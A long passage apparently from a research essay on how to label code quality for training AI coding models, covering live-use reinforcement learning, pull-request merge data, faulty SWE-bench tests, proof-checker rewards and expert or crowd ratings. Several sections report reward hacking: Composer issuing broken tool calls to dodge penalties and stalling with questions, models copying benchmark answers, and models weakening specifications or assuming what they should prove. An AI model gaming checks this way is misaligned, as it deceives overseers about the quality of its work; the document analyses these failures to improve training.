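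The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version concern behaviour that training has already changed. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before. The acceptance rate rose because the model left out suggestions that they would have rejected. Programmers probably like seeing fewer unwanted suggestions, but the higher rate does not show that the model writes better code.

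Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of text and code.
2. Cursor converts these responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights.
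3. The new version goes through a set of benchmarks, including Cursor's own, to check that it has not become worse in some unexpected way.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users and the cycle starts again.

Cursor tested the effect on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions with live users. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error or underlying rates, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

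None of the three measures tests whether the code is correct. If Composer wrote the tidy `last_items` function, the edit might stay in the code base for months before anyone passed n = 0 and found the bug, but most of the feedback used in training arrives within an hour.

### Two ways the reward went wrong

In both cases of reward hacking that the Composer team describes, the model took an action that carried no penalty, when a proper attempt would probably have been penalized.

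Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing structured commands called tool calls. At first the team discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. The model then learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. If success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success, an attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

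In the other case, Composer increasingly asked the user questions to put off difficult edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so asking a question instead of making a risky edit avoided any penalty for bad code. This was harder to fix because a good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous. The team noticed through monitoring that Composer's rate of editing had fallen steeply, and changed the reward function until the rate was stable.

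Tab can also avoid a negative reward by showing nothing, which earns zero. This does no harm, because Cursor wants Tab to show nothing when a suggestion is unlikely to help. Giving zero for doing nothing is safe if doing nothing is an acceptable result, which designers have to decide for each kind of task.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed when a model is trained on live use, because real users object to tricks that would raise a benchmark score. This is true of tricks that users can see, but training on live use gives little protection against code that looks finished and fails on a rare input.

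### Timing, habit and presentation

Programmers' responses to suggestions also depend on things that have little to do with the code. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) changed only the timing of suggestions in a coding assistant that nine experienced developers used for their normal work.

| When the suggestion appeared | Suggestions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
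| After every keystroke | 5,460 | 4.9% |
| After a fixed pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds | 1,225 | 15.4% |
| After a pause adapted to recent acceptance | 1,032 | 18.6% |

Without a pause, 8.7% of rejections came within 0.3 seconds, too fast for anyone to have read the suggestion. With adaptive timing, only 0.36% did. These instant rejections explain little of the improvement, because removing them would raise the no-pause acceptance rate only from 4.9% to 5.3%. Most of the extra rejections without a pause therefore look like ordinary rejections in the data. The three phases ran one after another with the same few people, so practice may have contributed, but a threefold rise in acceptance seems large for practice alone.

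Whether developers accept a suggestion also depends on habit. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. They built a model that uses 12 features, such as the developer's past acceptance rate, the project's past acceptance rate and the version of the code editor, to predict acceptance before the suggestion appears. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, it was right 92.2% of the time.

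None of the 12 features measured whether the suggested code was correct. The suggestion's length and its similarity to the code before it differed too little between accepted and rejected suggestions to be useful. Removing the editor's version lowered accuracy the most, by 9.6 points, while removing the developer's past acceptance rate lowered it by 3.9 points. The editor's version was a proxy for the AI model's version, so some of its influence may reflect real differences in quality.

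A developer of AI models can adjust for differences in how often programmers accept suggestions by subtracting each programmer's usual acceptance rate from the reward, which is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. For a programmer who accepts 40% of suggestions, an acceptance would count as 0.60 and a rejection as −0.40. For one who accepts 10%, the values would be 0.90 and −0.10. Responses that are unusual for a programmer would then have the most influence. This adjustment would not remove the effect of timing, and it could hide a real difference in quality if one programmer gets worse suggestions.

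Merge decisions are also partly predictable without reading the code. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, used only information available when a pull request opens. Their best model was right 92.0% of the time, barely better than the 91.8% achieved by always guessing "merged". Given one merged and one rejected pull request, the model ranked the merged one higher in about 68% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The lengths of the description and the title were more useful for prediction than most measures of the size of the change.

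Longer text can also go with rejection. Among the 1,130 security-related pull requests by agents in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the rejected ones had longer titles on average. A reward model that takes the title and description as input could learn either pattern and apply it where it does not hold.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that test results helped to predict merges, as did a message explaining what had changed and why. To stop their models from learning shortcuts, they searched all their data sets for features that predict a label without reflecting quality, and deleted material such as bot notices, signatures and web addresses from the text before training. In merge data, a title containing "do not merge" would be such a shortcut, as would anything that identifies a project that merges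 almost everything.

### A case where filtered merge data helped

Merge decisions can still be useful for choosing which changes a model should imitate. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, collected 16.4 million pull requests from GitHub and kept 3.05 million, or 18.6%. A pull request could fail for more than one reason:

| Reason for removal | Share of all pull requests |
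|---|---|
| No change to the main source code | 38.1% |
| Probably made by a bot | 25.1% |
| Not merged or not approved | 24.5% |
| Original file or list of changes empty | 13.7% |
| Edit did not reproduce the merged code | 4.1% |

For the last check, the researchers rewrote each change as a set of search-and-replace edits, applied these to the old code, and discarded the example unless the result matched the merged code exactly. They also added the text of any linked bug report, since many descriptions contain little more than "Fixes #123". Finally, they removed changes to more than five source files and kept at most 2,000 pull requests from any one project, which left about 2 million.

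A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this material, then further trained on solving reported problems, solved 30.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 20.4% when trained on a similar amount of less strictly filtered GitHub data, and 17.6% without any pull-request data. These scores are low by current standards, but the comparison is informative because the starting model was the same.

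The 10-point gain cannot be attributed entirely to the filters, because the two data sets also differed in the format of the edits and in the linked bug reports. In smaller runs on Python alone, switching to the ordinary format lowered the score from 27.8% to 24.4%, and leaving out the bug reports lowered it to 25.7%. No run changed only the filters. The scores also come from tests, so they do not show whether maintainers would have accepted more of the model's changes.

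Zhu and colleagues used merged changes as examples to copy and discarded the unmerged ones, so they did not have to assume that a rejected pull request contained bad code, which is the problem Peralta and colleagues describe. That problem is harder to avoid when training a reward model, because the training data must include examples to rank lower. *Themis* (2026), a project that trains reward models for code, takes some of its preference pairs from commits that change a single file for a single purpose, which makes it easier to tell which quality the newer version improved.

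### Which outcomes to keep, drop or relabel

The evidence supports treating different outcomes differently. The rules below assume that the developer can see the full history of the pull request or editing session.

| Outcome | Treatment | Label to record |
|---|---|---|
| Merged after human review without revision | Keep | Acceptable to this project, but not proven correct |
| Merged after the agent revised it | Relabel | Revised version preferred to the first, provided the revision does what the reviewer asked |
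| Merged after the reviewer edited it | Relabel | Reviewer's version preferred to the agent's |
| Rejected with a failing test or a named bug | Keep | Incorrect, once someone has confirmed that the change caused the failure |
| Rejected over style or conventions | Relabel | Worse on that criterion only |
| Rejected as a duplicate, superseded or abandoned | Drop | None |
| Rejected without a visible reason | Drop | None |
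| Suggestion dismissed within 0.3 seconds | Drop | None |
| Broken tool call or other invalid output | Keep | Failed attempt |

The check on failing tests matters because, as OpenAI notes of coding benchmarks, a pull request's description, code and tests do not always match.

If Peralta and colleagues' sample is representative, these rules would keep about 7,100 of their 9,799 pull requests. Around 4,900 would be plain merges, 950 would become preference pairs and 1,290 would be rejections for a clear fault. Rejections would fall from 37% of the data to about 18%.

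Dropping the silent rejections could introduce another bias. Maintainers may not bother to comment on hopeless work. If so, the remaining rejections would mostly be near misses, and the training data would contain few examples of really bad code. The developer could check this by having engineers review a hundred silent rejections mixed with a hundred merges, without telling them which were which. If the engineers turned down nearly all the silent rejections, the developer could put those rejections back with a lower weight.

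Comparisons should stay within one project, and preferably within one reported problem, so that the reward model cannot score well by recognising projects that merge nearly everything. When the label is meant to be about code, the developer should also remove the title and description from the reward model's input.

Waiting before counting a merge as a success can reveal bugs that the reviewer missed. A maintainer who merges the tidy `last_items` function may have to fix it a month later, when somebody calls it with n = 0. The original and fixed versions then form a preference pair with a known reason, which is more useful than the original merge.

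## Tests and formal proofs as expert judgement in written form

A maintainer who fixes the bug in `last_items` will usually add a test for n = 0. Anyone can then check any version of the function for that bug in a fraction of a second, without remembering how Python slices a list. An AI developer can use the same test to label thousands of model outputs without asking a rater.

An engineer still had to decide that n = 0 should return an empty list. If that decision is wrong or incomplete, every label that depends on it has the same bias.

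### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose an engineer wants a routine that sorts a list of whole numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in order. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the specification goes on a line that starts with `ensures`:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
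{
  b := [];
}
```

The condition is that whenever position i comes before position j in the output, the number at i is no larger than the number at j. This program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no positions to compare, so the condition holds, the proof is valid, and the verifier accepts the program even though it is useless.

Adding conditions one at a time shows how easy it is to stop too early.

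| What the specification requires of the output | A program that meets it without sorting properly | Its output for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| In order | Return an empty list | [] |
| In order, and as long as the input | Return that many zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, as long as the input, and containing the same values | Keep one of each value and fill up with copies of the smallest | [1, 1, 3] |
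| In order, with each value as often as in the input | None | – |

In Dafny, the last requirement takes one more line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. A multiset records how often each item occurs but not their order.

With both lines in place, a proof guarantees that for every list of whole numbers, of any length, the routine finishes and returns the same numbers in ascending order. Only one output fits that description. If the list held records of people sorted by age, however, two people of the same age could come out in either order, and the engineer would need to add a condition if their order mattered. The proof does not limit how long the routine takes, and it cannot show whether the customer wanted the largest number first.

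The test `sort([3, 1, 3]) == [1, 3, 3]` catches all three of the bad programs above, but a program that returns [1, 3, 3] for every input would pass it. Tests and specifications can both be too weak, since a test like this sets the exact answer for only one input, while a specification sets only some property of the answer for every input.

The middle column of the table can also be used as an easy check on a specification. Before using a specification to label a model's work, the developer can write a few deliberately wrong programs and confirm that the verifier rejects them, then write a few correct programs that work in different ways and confirm that it accepts them.

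### What engineers found in the SWE-bench tests

SWE-bench, the larger collection behind SWE-bench Verified, is the best-studied case of engineers' tests serving as labels. A model receives a bug report or request and the project's code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests used to check its solution. The solution counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the original fix and breaks none of the tests that passed before.

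One example in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) concerns scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The bug report describes code that ignores an option called `copy`. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with one exact wording. The maintainers had settled that wording in a discussion the model could not read, so almost any reasonable solution would fail.

To find such problems, OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience, who first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that its own engineers had labelled. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 problems and rated the faults from 0 to 3. OpenAI kept the worst of the three ratings and removed any problem with a rating of 2 or 3.

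Keeping the worst rating is nearly the opposite of NVIDIA's rule of keeping the labels closest to each other, and it suits a search for faults better. Suppose each developer spots a real fault 60% of the time, raises a false alarm on 10% of sound problems, and makes mistakes independently of the others. Keeping the worst rating catches 94% of the faults, compared with 65% for a majority vote. It also discards 27% of the sound problems instead of 3%, which is acceptable when there are plenty of them.

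The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems in all, and on 13 August 2024 it released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-4o model scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. The new set contained fewer hard problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so faulty tests had probably lowered the model's original score.

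Eighteen months later, OpenAI gave up on the cleaned set as well. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 23 February 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82.

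Three developers reviewed each of the 82 problems in 2024, and none flagged a serious fault, so their mistakes were probably not independent. They had to imagine which other solutions a test might reject. By 2026, OpenAI could start from the problems that a strong model kept failing.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI examined only problems that a model had trouble solving. The 82 problems it found are 16% of the 500, which is a minimum for the whole set. Examining only failures is also a poor way to find tests that are too easy, since a model will usually pass those.

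Models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them comes from the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from Django's release notes. Using this test in training would reward the model for remembering a name.

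### Engineers and agents audit the same tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later that year, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

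An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents inspected the code, ran the tests several times and summarised their findings, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, judging it from the description, the tests and the accepted solution before looking at the automated analysis.

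| | Agents with a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks marked broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of the 286 reviewed | 70% | 87% |
| Tests that check too little, as a share of all tasks | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers' choice of fault overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. That figure may overstate the agreement, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis before choosing a label.

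Nobody has an independent count of the faults, so the extra 49 tasks could be faults that the agents missed or false alarms by the engineers. OpenAI leans towards missed faults and describes the agents' labels as conservative. The gap was widest for tests that check too little, which the engineers flagged in about 69 tasks and the agents in 30. An agent that runs the tests can see a correct solution fail, but to notice a missing test it has to think of what the tests leave out, and engineers may still be better at that.

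Both counts leave out the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. This is lower than OpenAI's estimate, as expected, because OpenAI's also includes tests that are too lenient.

OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds, which the sorting routine can illustrate.

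| Fault | How it could arise for a sorting routine | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The test calls a helper named `merge_halves`, which the request never mentions | Correct code fails |
| Underspecified request | The request is "sort the list", and the tests expect the largest number first | Reasonable code fails |
| Tests that check too little | The only test uses a list that is already in order | Wrong code passes |
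| Misleading request | The request asks for ascending order, and the tests check for descending order | Code that follows the request fails |

More tests would help with the third fault but could make the first one worse. The `merge_halves` case resembles a real one. A fix in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, happened to add a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, so every solution without it fails before any test runs.

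The engineers who wrote these tests did not do bad work. They wrote them to check one particular fix, which they could see and discuss, and SWE-bench later used them to judge every possible fix. OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will write benchmarks from scratch for testing models. It does not propose going back to raters. The same advice presumably applies to tests used for training.

Even a fair test can reward the wrong behaviour if the model can look up the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

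### Training a model against a proof checker

A proof covers every input, so it leaves no untested case for a model to exploit. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because a small, trustworthy checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model must then try again.

A verifier such as Dafny's usually needs help from the programmer, though. To prove that a search for x finds its first occurrence, the verifier needs a statement that, each time round the loop, none of the positions already passed contained x. Programmers have to write this statement, called a loop invariant, along with other hints known as proof annotations. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that these annotations require knowledge of logic that most software developers have never been exposed to. Most developers, and not only crowd workers,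 are therefore unqualified to write them.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a program and its annotations from a specification that the models may not change. A model has up to 20 turns, in which it can run the verifier, read which parts of the proof failed, run the program and submit.

The obvious reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the program and 0 if it does not. This teaches a weak model very little, because training works by comparing several attempts at the same task. If they all fail, they all score 0, and a proof that lacks a single line looks no better than a program that doesn't compile. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit:

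```
score = weighted share of the required proof steps that succeed (0 to 1)
        + 2 if the verifier accepts the program and the proof is honest
        − 1 if the program changes the specification
        − 3 if it assumes something that it was supposed to prove
```

A model also loses the bonus of 2 if it changes the specification. The penalties exist because the verifier checks whatever it receives. A model could delete the line about multisets from the sorting specification, or add a condition that the input has at most one item, so that returning the input unchanged would pass. It could also insert a statement that makes the verifier accept the result without proof. Ma and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which models that wrote their own specifications produced weakened ones.

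Here is how the rule would treat several attempts at the sorting routine, if its two conditions were the only things to prove:

| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Sorts correctly, with a complete proof | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Returns an empty list, so only "in order" can be proved | 0.5 |
| Sorts correctly, but without the annotations to prove either condition | 0 |
| Deletes the multiset condition and returns an empty list | 1 − 1 = 0 |
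| Submits nothing | −1.5 |
| Tells the verifier to assume both conditions | 1 − 3 = −2 |

The order is mostly sensible, but the empty list scores higher than a correct routine that lacks its proof. Partial credit can therefore favour an empty answer until some attempts earn the full bonus. Ma and colleagues reduce this risk by first training a separate model only to write annotations, then using it to fill in the proof for each submission. If it succeeds, the correct routine scores 3, but no annotation can prove the empty list correct.

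The method worked well on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people. The figures are for programs the researchers kept out of training.

| Training | Programs written and proved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% |
| Reward for pass or fail only | 71.0% |
| Partial credit, without the annotation model | 88.7% |
| Partial credit, with the annotation model | 93.5% |

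Imitating existing proofs made the model worse than it was at the start. All five percentages are consistent with a test set of 62 programs. If that was its size, the gain from partial credit over pass-or-fail was 14 programs, which is convincing, but the gain from the annotation model was only three, which could be chance.

The gains also carried over to ordinary code. Ma and colleagues used SWE-Proof, which pairs problems from SWE-bench Verified with formal specifications. These have a median length of 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. After training, the model also produced a working change to the real project for 72.5% of unseen problems, up from 59.6%. A change counted as working if it passed the project's own tests, so any faults that OpenAI found in those tests also affect this result.

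None of these safeguards checks the specification itself. If the engineer had forgotten the multiset condition, the empty list would have earned the full 3 points. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the same problem in Dafny, where a program may verify against a specification too weak to capture what its author meant.

### The price of a specification, and who writes it

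Specifications take a lot of expert time to write. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites a project in which two computer scientists took about 220 hours to specify 50 beginner-level programs, or 4.4 hours per program if the figure is their combined time. At that rate, writing one specification takes about as long as labelling 11 or 12 pairs of answers in Liu and colleagues' study, where developers spent a combined 23 minutes on each pair. But a model in training may make hundreds of attempts at the same task, and one specification can be used to label all of them. For a task that comes up only once, asking engineers to judge the answers takes less time.

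Yan and colleagues tried to avoid the hours of human work. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write specifications for 20,000 Dafny functions, most of them translated from Python, and used the verifier to check each one, with up to ten rounds of repairs. People designed the instructions and spot-checked the results. A search for existing Dafny programs had yielded only about 1,200 usable ones.

The verifier can confirm that such a specification matches the code, but the model derived the specification from that code. Given the tidy `last_items` function, a model could correctly specify that it returns the whole list when n is 0, and the proof would succeed with the bug included in the specification. Yan and colleagues suggest deriving one specification from the user's request and another from the code, then having the verifier check that the two are equivalent. Where they differ, as they should at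 n = 0, an engineer could decide which is right. *Re:Form* deals only with writing the specifications, so the full comparison remains a proposal.

A model that is rewarded whenever its specification verifies can earn the reward with an empty specification, because one that requires nothing is true of every program. One defence is to measure how strong the specification is. For example, "in order, with each value as often as in the input" is stronger than "in order", since anything that meets the former also meets the latter, and software can check this. Yan and colleagues compared the strength of their models' specifications with that of reference specifications and found that reinforcement learning increased the share that were stronger than the reference. This comparison guards against empty specifications but does not show that a specification matches what anyone wanted, particularly when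 another model wrote the reference.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to be practical for most real software. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's Claude model proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

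The specifications came from work that engineers had already done. Many open-source projects have fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the project turned the expected outcome of each fuzz test into a formal property. For every input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The work took a few weeks.

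According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, so people will not read them, but they do not need to. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library.

This means that one kind of judgement used in labelling code now takes much less work. The generalist developers in Liu and colleagues' study might well have answered "equal" to the question of whether a library can crash on a malformed input. A model can now sometimes settle that question for every input up to a fixed size.

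However, the property is weak. The sorting routine that returns an empty list would pass because it never crashes. The guarantee also applies to a simplified computer with one thread and a fixed amount of memory, and OpenNET notes that it does not cover problems with multithreading, dynamic linking or faulty hardware.

Such gaps can leave bugs in software that has been proved correct. A post on kirancodes.me describes about 19 hours of fuzzing a file-compression library that had been verified in Lean, another proof system. More than 105 million runs found one memory vulnerability and four inputs that caused crashes. The bugs included a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program relies on and that was assumed correct in the proof.

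In another part of Anthropic's project, the team tested a specification too large to check by reading, a formal description of how Python behaves. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows this specification. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and the standard one. Because of the proof, the comparison tested whether the specification matches real Python. OpenNET reports that the results matched 99.95% of the time and that the differences, which would be around 850 programs, were known edge cases.

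### What a pass leaves undecided

Proofs are becoming easier to produce, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells help with these, but the evidence from SWE-bench also supports their claim. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified". A label that records only "verified" is ambiguous in the same way. The developer should store the specification with the label, so that a later reader can tell whether the program was proved to sort a list correctly or only not to crash.

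Some requirements cannot be formally specified. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) discusses TLA+, a language for specifying systems in which many things happen at once. An engineer can use it to require that no more than one traffic light is ever green, but it cannot express some other properties. No specification language can express that a new colleague can follow the code, or that a change fits the way the rest of a project works. METR's maintainers rejected changes for such reasons after the tests had passed.

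*PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) builds this division of labour into a tool. A team reviews and signs off what the software should do, the Verus verifier checks the proof, and tests cover whatever the proof cannot. The tool is a prototype from November 2026, and its makers' chart of the review time it would save is illustrative, not measured.

Crowd workers can seldom write a formal specification, but perhaps they could check one, though there is little evidence on this. Translating the specification into plain language for them seems risky, because a model may paraphrase "the output is in order" as "the list gets sorted", which is what the author meant but not what the specification requires. Showing workers concrete cases avoids this problem. Software can search for outputs that the specification allows, and a worker who has never programmed can be asked whether [] is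 an acceptable result of sorting [3, 1, 3].

Crowd workers could spot a weak specification from the outputs it accepts only where the right answer is obvious to an outsider, as it is with sorting but not with memory management. Researchers could easily test this by taking specifications that engineers consider sound, removing one condition from half of them, and showing crowd workers and engineers the same accepted outputs. The share of weakened specifications that each group caught would also compare the two groups on the same items with a known right answer, a comparison that is missing for code in general.

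## Design judgements, where no test settles the matter

No proof can settle whether a code base needs the `last_items` function, or how easily the next maintainer can change it. The design of screens and physical products raises similar questions, and a developer who wants labels for such questions has to ask people.

### Whether a class is maintainable

*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) describes one set of expert ratings as the most reliable available for software. Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2020), in *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, collected these ratings from 70 software engineers, quality analysts and researchers at companies such as BMW, Facebook and Oracle. The volunteers submitted 1,976 ratings of Java classes (units of code that normally fill one file each) from nine projects. They rated each class's readability, clarity of meaning, complexity, need to be split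 up and overall maintainability on a four-step scale with no neutral option.

The researchers treated two ratings of the same class as significantly different if the five answers were more than five steps apart in total. By this measure, 17% of 2,872 pairs of ratings differed significantly, but only 10% of pairs from the same company did. Colleagues may share conventions or be used to the same kind of software. Two experts gave almost opposite answers to every question about one class. It mixed simple and complex methods, and had cryptic variable names but good documentation, so each expert could find evidence for their ratings.

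The volunteers could not meet to argue, so an algorithm, which Dawid and Skene made popular, combined their ratings:

1. Each rating starts with a weight. Ratings that contradict themselves get zero, hasty ones get less than the rest, and the researchers discarded the fastest altogether.
2. The algorithm uses the weights to estimate the most probable label for each class.
3. It compares each expert's ratings with those labels to estimate how often that expert is wrong.
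4. It recalculates the labels, giving more weight to experts with fewer errors, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

The researchers did not consider job titles or years of experience, partly because their industrial partners had found that long experience did not guarantee reliability. They dropped classes with fewer than three valid ratings, which left 519 classes.

Wong and Tan measured their raters' reliability against known answers, but for design judgements, an expert's ratings get more weight when they agree with those of other experts. An expert who is alone in noticing a real problem therefore gets less weight.

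The consensus label was positive for 78% of the classes, so a model that always answered "maintainable" would be right 78% of the time and find no problems. Compared with the consensus, the average expert had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.88. That score is inflated because each expert's ratings helped to form the consensus. In a follow-up, *Human-level ordinal maintainability prediction based on static code metrics*, Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2021) worked on predicting expert judgements from measurements of the code. A model that does this well has learned what experts expect, which may differ from what maintenance later costs. The team included older releases of some projects so that others could compare the two. None of this work trained a model to write more maintainable code.

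The ratings also cover only individual classes. They leave out duplication between classes and how heavily classes depend on each other, because judging these would have taken too long. A model could therefore learn almost nothing from this data set about software architecture, where an experienced engineer's judgement is probably hardest to replace.

### A crowd that misjudged brackets

An experiment in mechanical engineering shows that giving weight to raters who agree with each other can produce badly wrong results. For *When Crowdsourcing Fails* (2015), Burnap, Ren and colleagues asked 181 Mechanical Turk workers to rate the strength of eight metal brackets from 1 to 5. The brackets had different shapes but contained the same amount of material. The true scores came from a computer simulation of how much each bracket deformed under the same load. The question therefore had a right answer,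 but most people cannot see it in a drawing.

The crowd's average rating had a mean squared error of 1.00, or a typical error of about one point on a five-point scale. If the true scores were evenly spread, giving every bracket a 3 would have produced a mean squared error of about 1.7, so the crowd showed some ability to judge the brackets, but not much.

Averaging failed because the competent workers were heavily outnumbered. If ten people correctly rate a bracket 5 and ninety rate it 2, the average is 2.3.

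The researchers tried to identify the competent workers with a statistical model, which assumed that people without expertise guess, so their ratings scatter while experts' ratings converge. In simulated crowds that behaved this way, the model worked well once there were enough experts. With the real crowd, its error was 1.73, worse than simple averaging and about as bad as rating every bracket 3.

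The researchers found the reason when they grouped workers with similar answers. Only one of the five groups was close to the simulation, with an error of 0.54. The other four had errors between 1.4 and 6.0, but their members agreed with each other just as consistently. Removing those four groups did not help either. The error of the average rose to 1.23, because their mistakes had partly cancelled out other people's.

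Adding ten simulated raters who were always right was enough for the model to pick the correct group. A few raters whose skill the developer has checked separately may therefore be more useful than a larger crowd. But Burnap and colleagues' "experts" were the crowd workers whose answers turned out to be close to the simulation. No engineers rated the brackets, so the study does not measure how much better an engineer would have done.

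Schnappinger and colleagues' algorithm has the same weakness in principle. It matters less here because most of the 70 professionals can presumably read Java, but it could still matter for a problem that only a few specialists would recognise.

### Rankings, comments, sketches and edits

Interface designers rarely rank screens at work. Those interviewed for Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, estimated that they spent 9% of their time on such tasks and 33% on revising designs. The researchers, who work at Apple, therefore tested whether designers give better training data when the task is closer to their job.

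An open-weight Qwen model generated web pages from written descriptions, and UIClip, a model that scores screenshots, filtered out the worst. Then 21 designers with 2 to more than 30 years of experience spent ten and a half minutes on each of four tasks. They chose the better of two pages, wrote comments on a page, drew boxes or points on a page with a comment on each, and edited a page directly in design software.

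The edits gave preference pairs directly, with the designer's version preferred to the original. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page to follow the criticism, and the researchers labelled the new version as better. The model could also use the sketches to identify which piece of code each comment was about.

Six members of the research team then chose the better page in each pair from a sample, without knowing which page the label favoured. The researchers also trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to train the Qwen model.

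| Feedback | Items collected | Researchers agreed with the label | Effect on the Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 49.2% | Slightly worse |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | Little or no change |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Best result |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | Better |

Each row took the same amount of designers' time, about 3.7 hours in total, so the comparison is close to the choice a developer faces. Rankings were by far the quickest to collect, but the researchers agreed with them no more often than chance. Edits had the most reliable labels, but sketches did better, probably because there were nearly three times as many of them.

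The agreement figures come from different kinds of pairs, however. In the ranking task, designers chose between two pages that had both passed the UIClip filter. An edited page is a professional's attempt to improve the original, so the better of the two should be easier to recognise. The figures are therefore better evidence of which task produces clear pairs than of how reliable designers are.

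Another problem is that six members of the research team also judged the final models, in 405 blind comparisons. Feedback that matched the researchers' taste was likely to produce pages they preferred. If the rankings recorded something that designers value and the researchers don't, it would have looked like noise in this experiment. Having the designers judge the finished pages would have settled the point.

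In a second experiment, the reward model trained on 181 sketches also improved two other Qwen models, and judges preferred the better model's pages to GPT-5's. UIClip may account for some of the improvement, because the reward model started from UIClip and was also trained on pairs that UIClip had labelled. Training with UIClip alone had already improved the first Qwen model, but the second experiment did not include a version trained that way.

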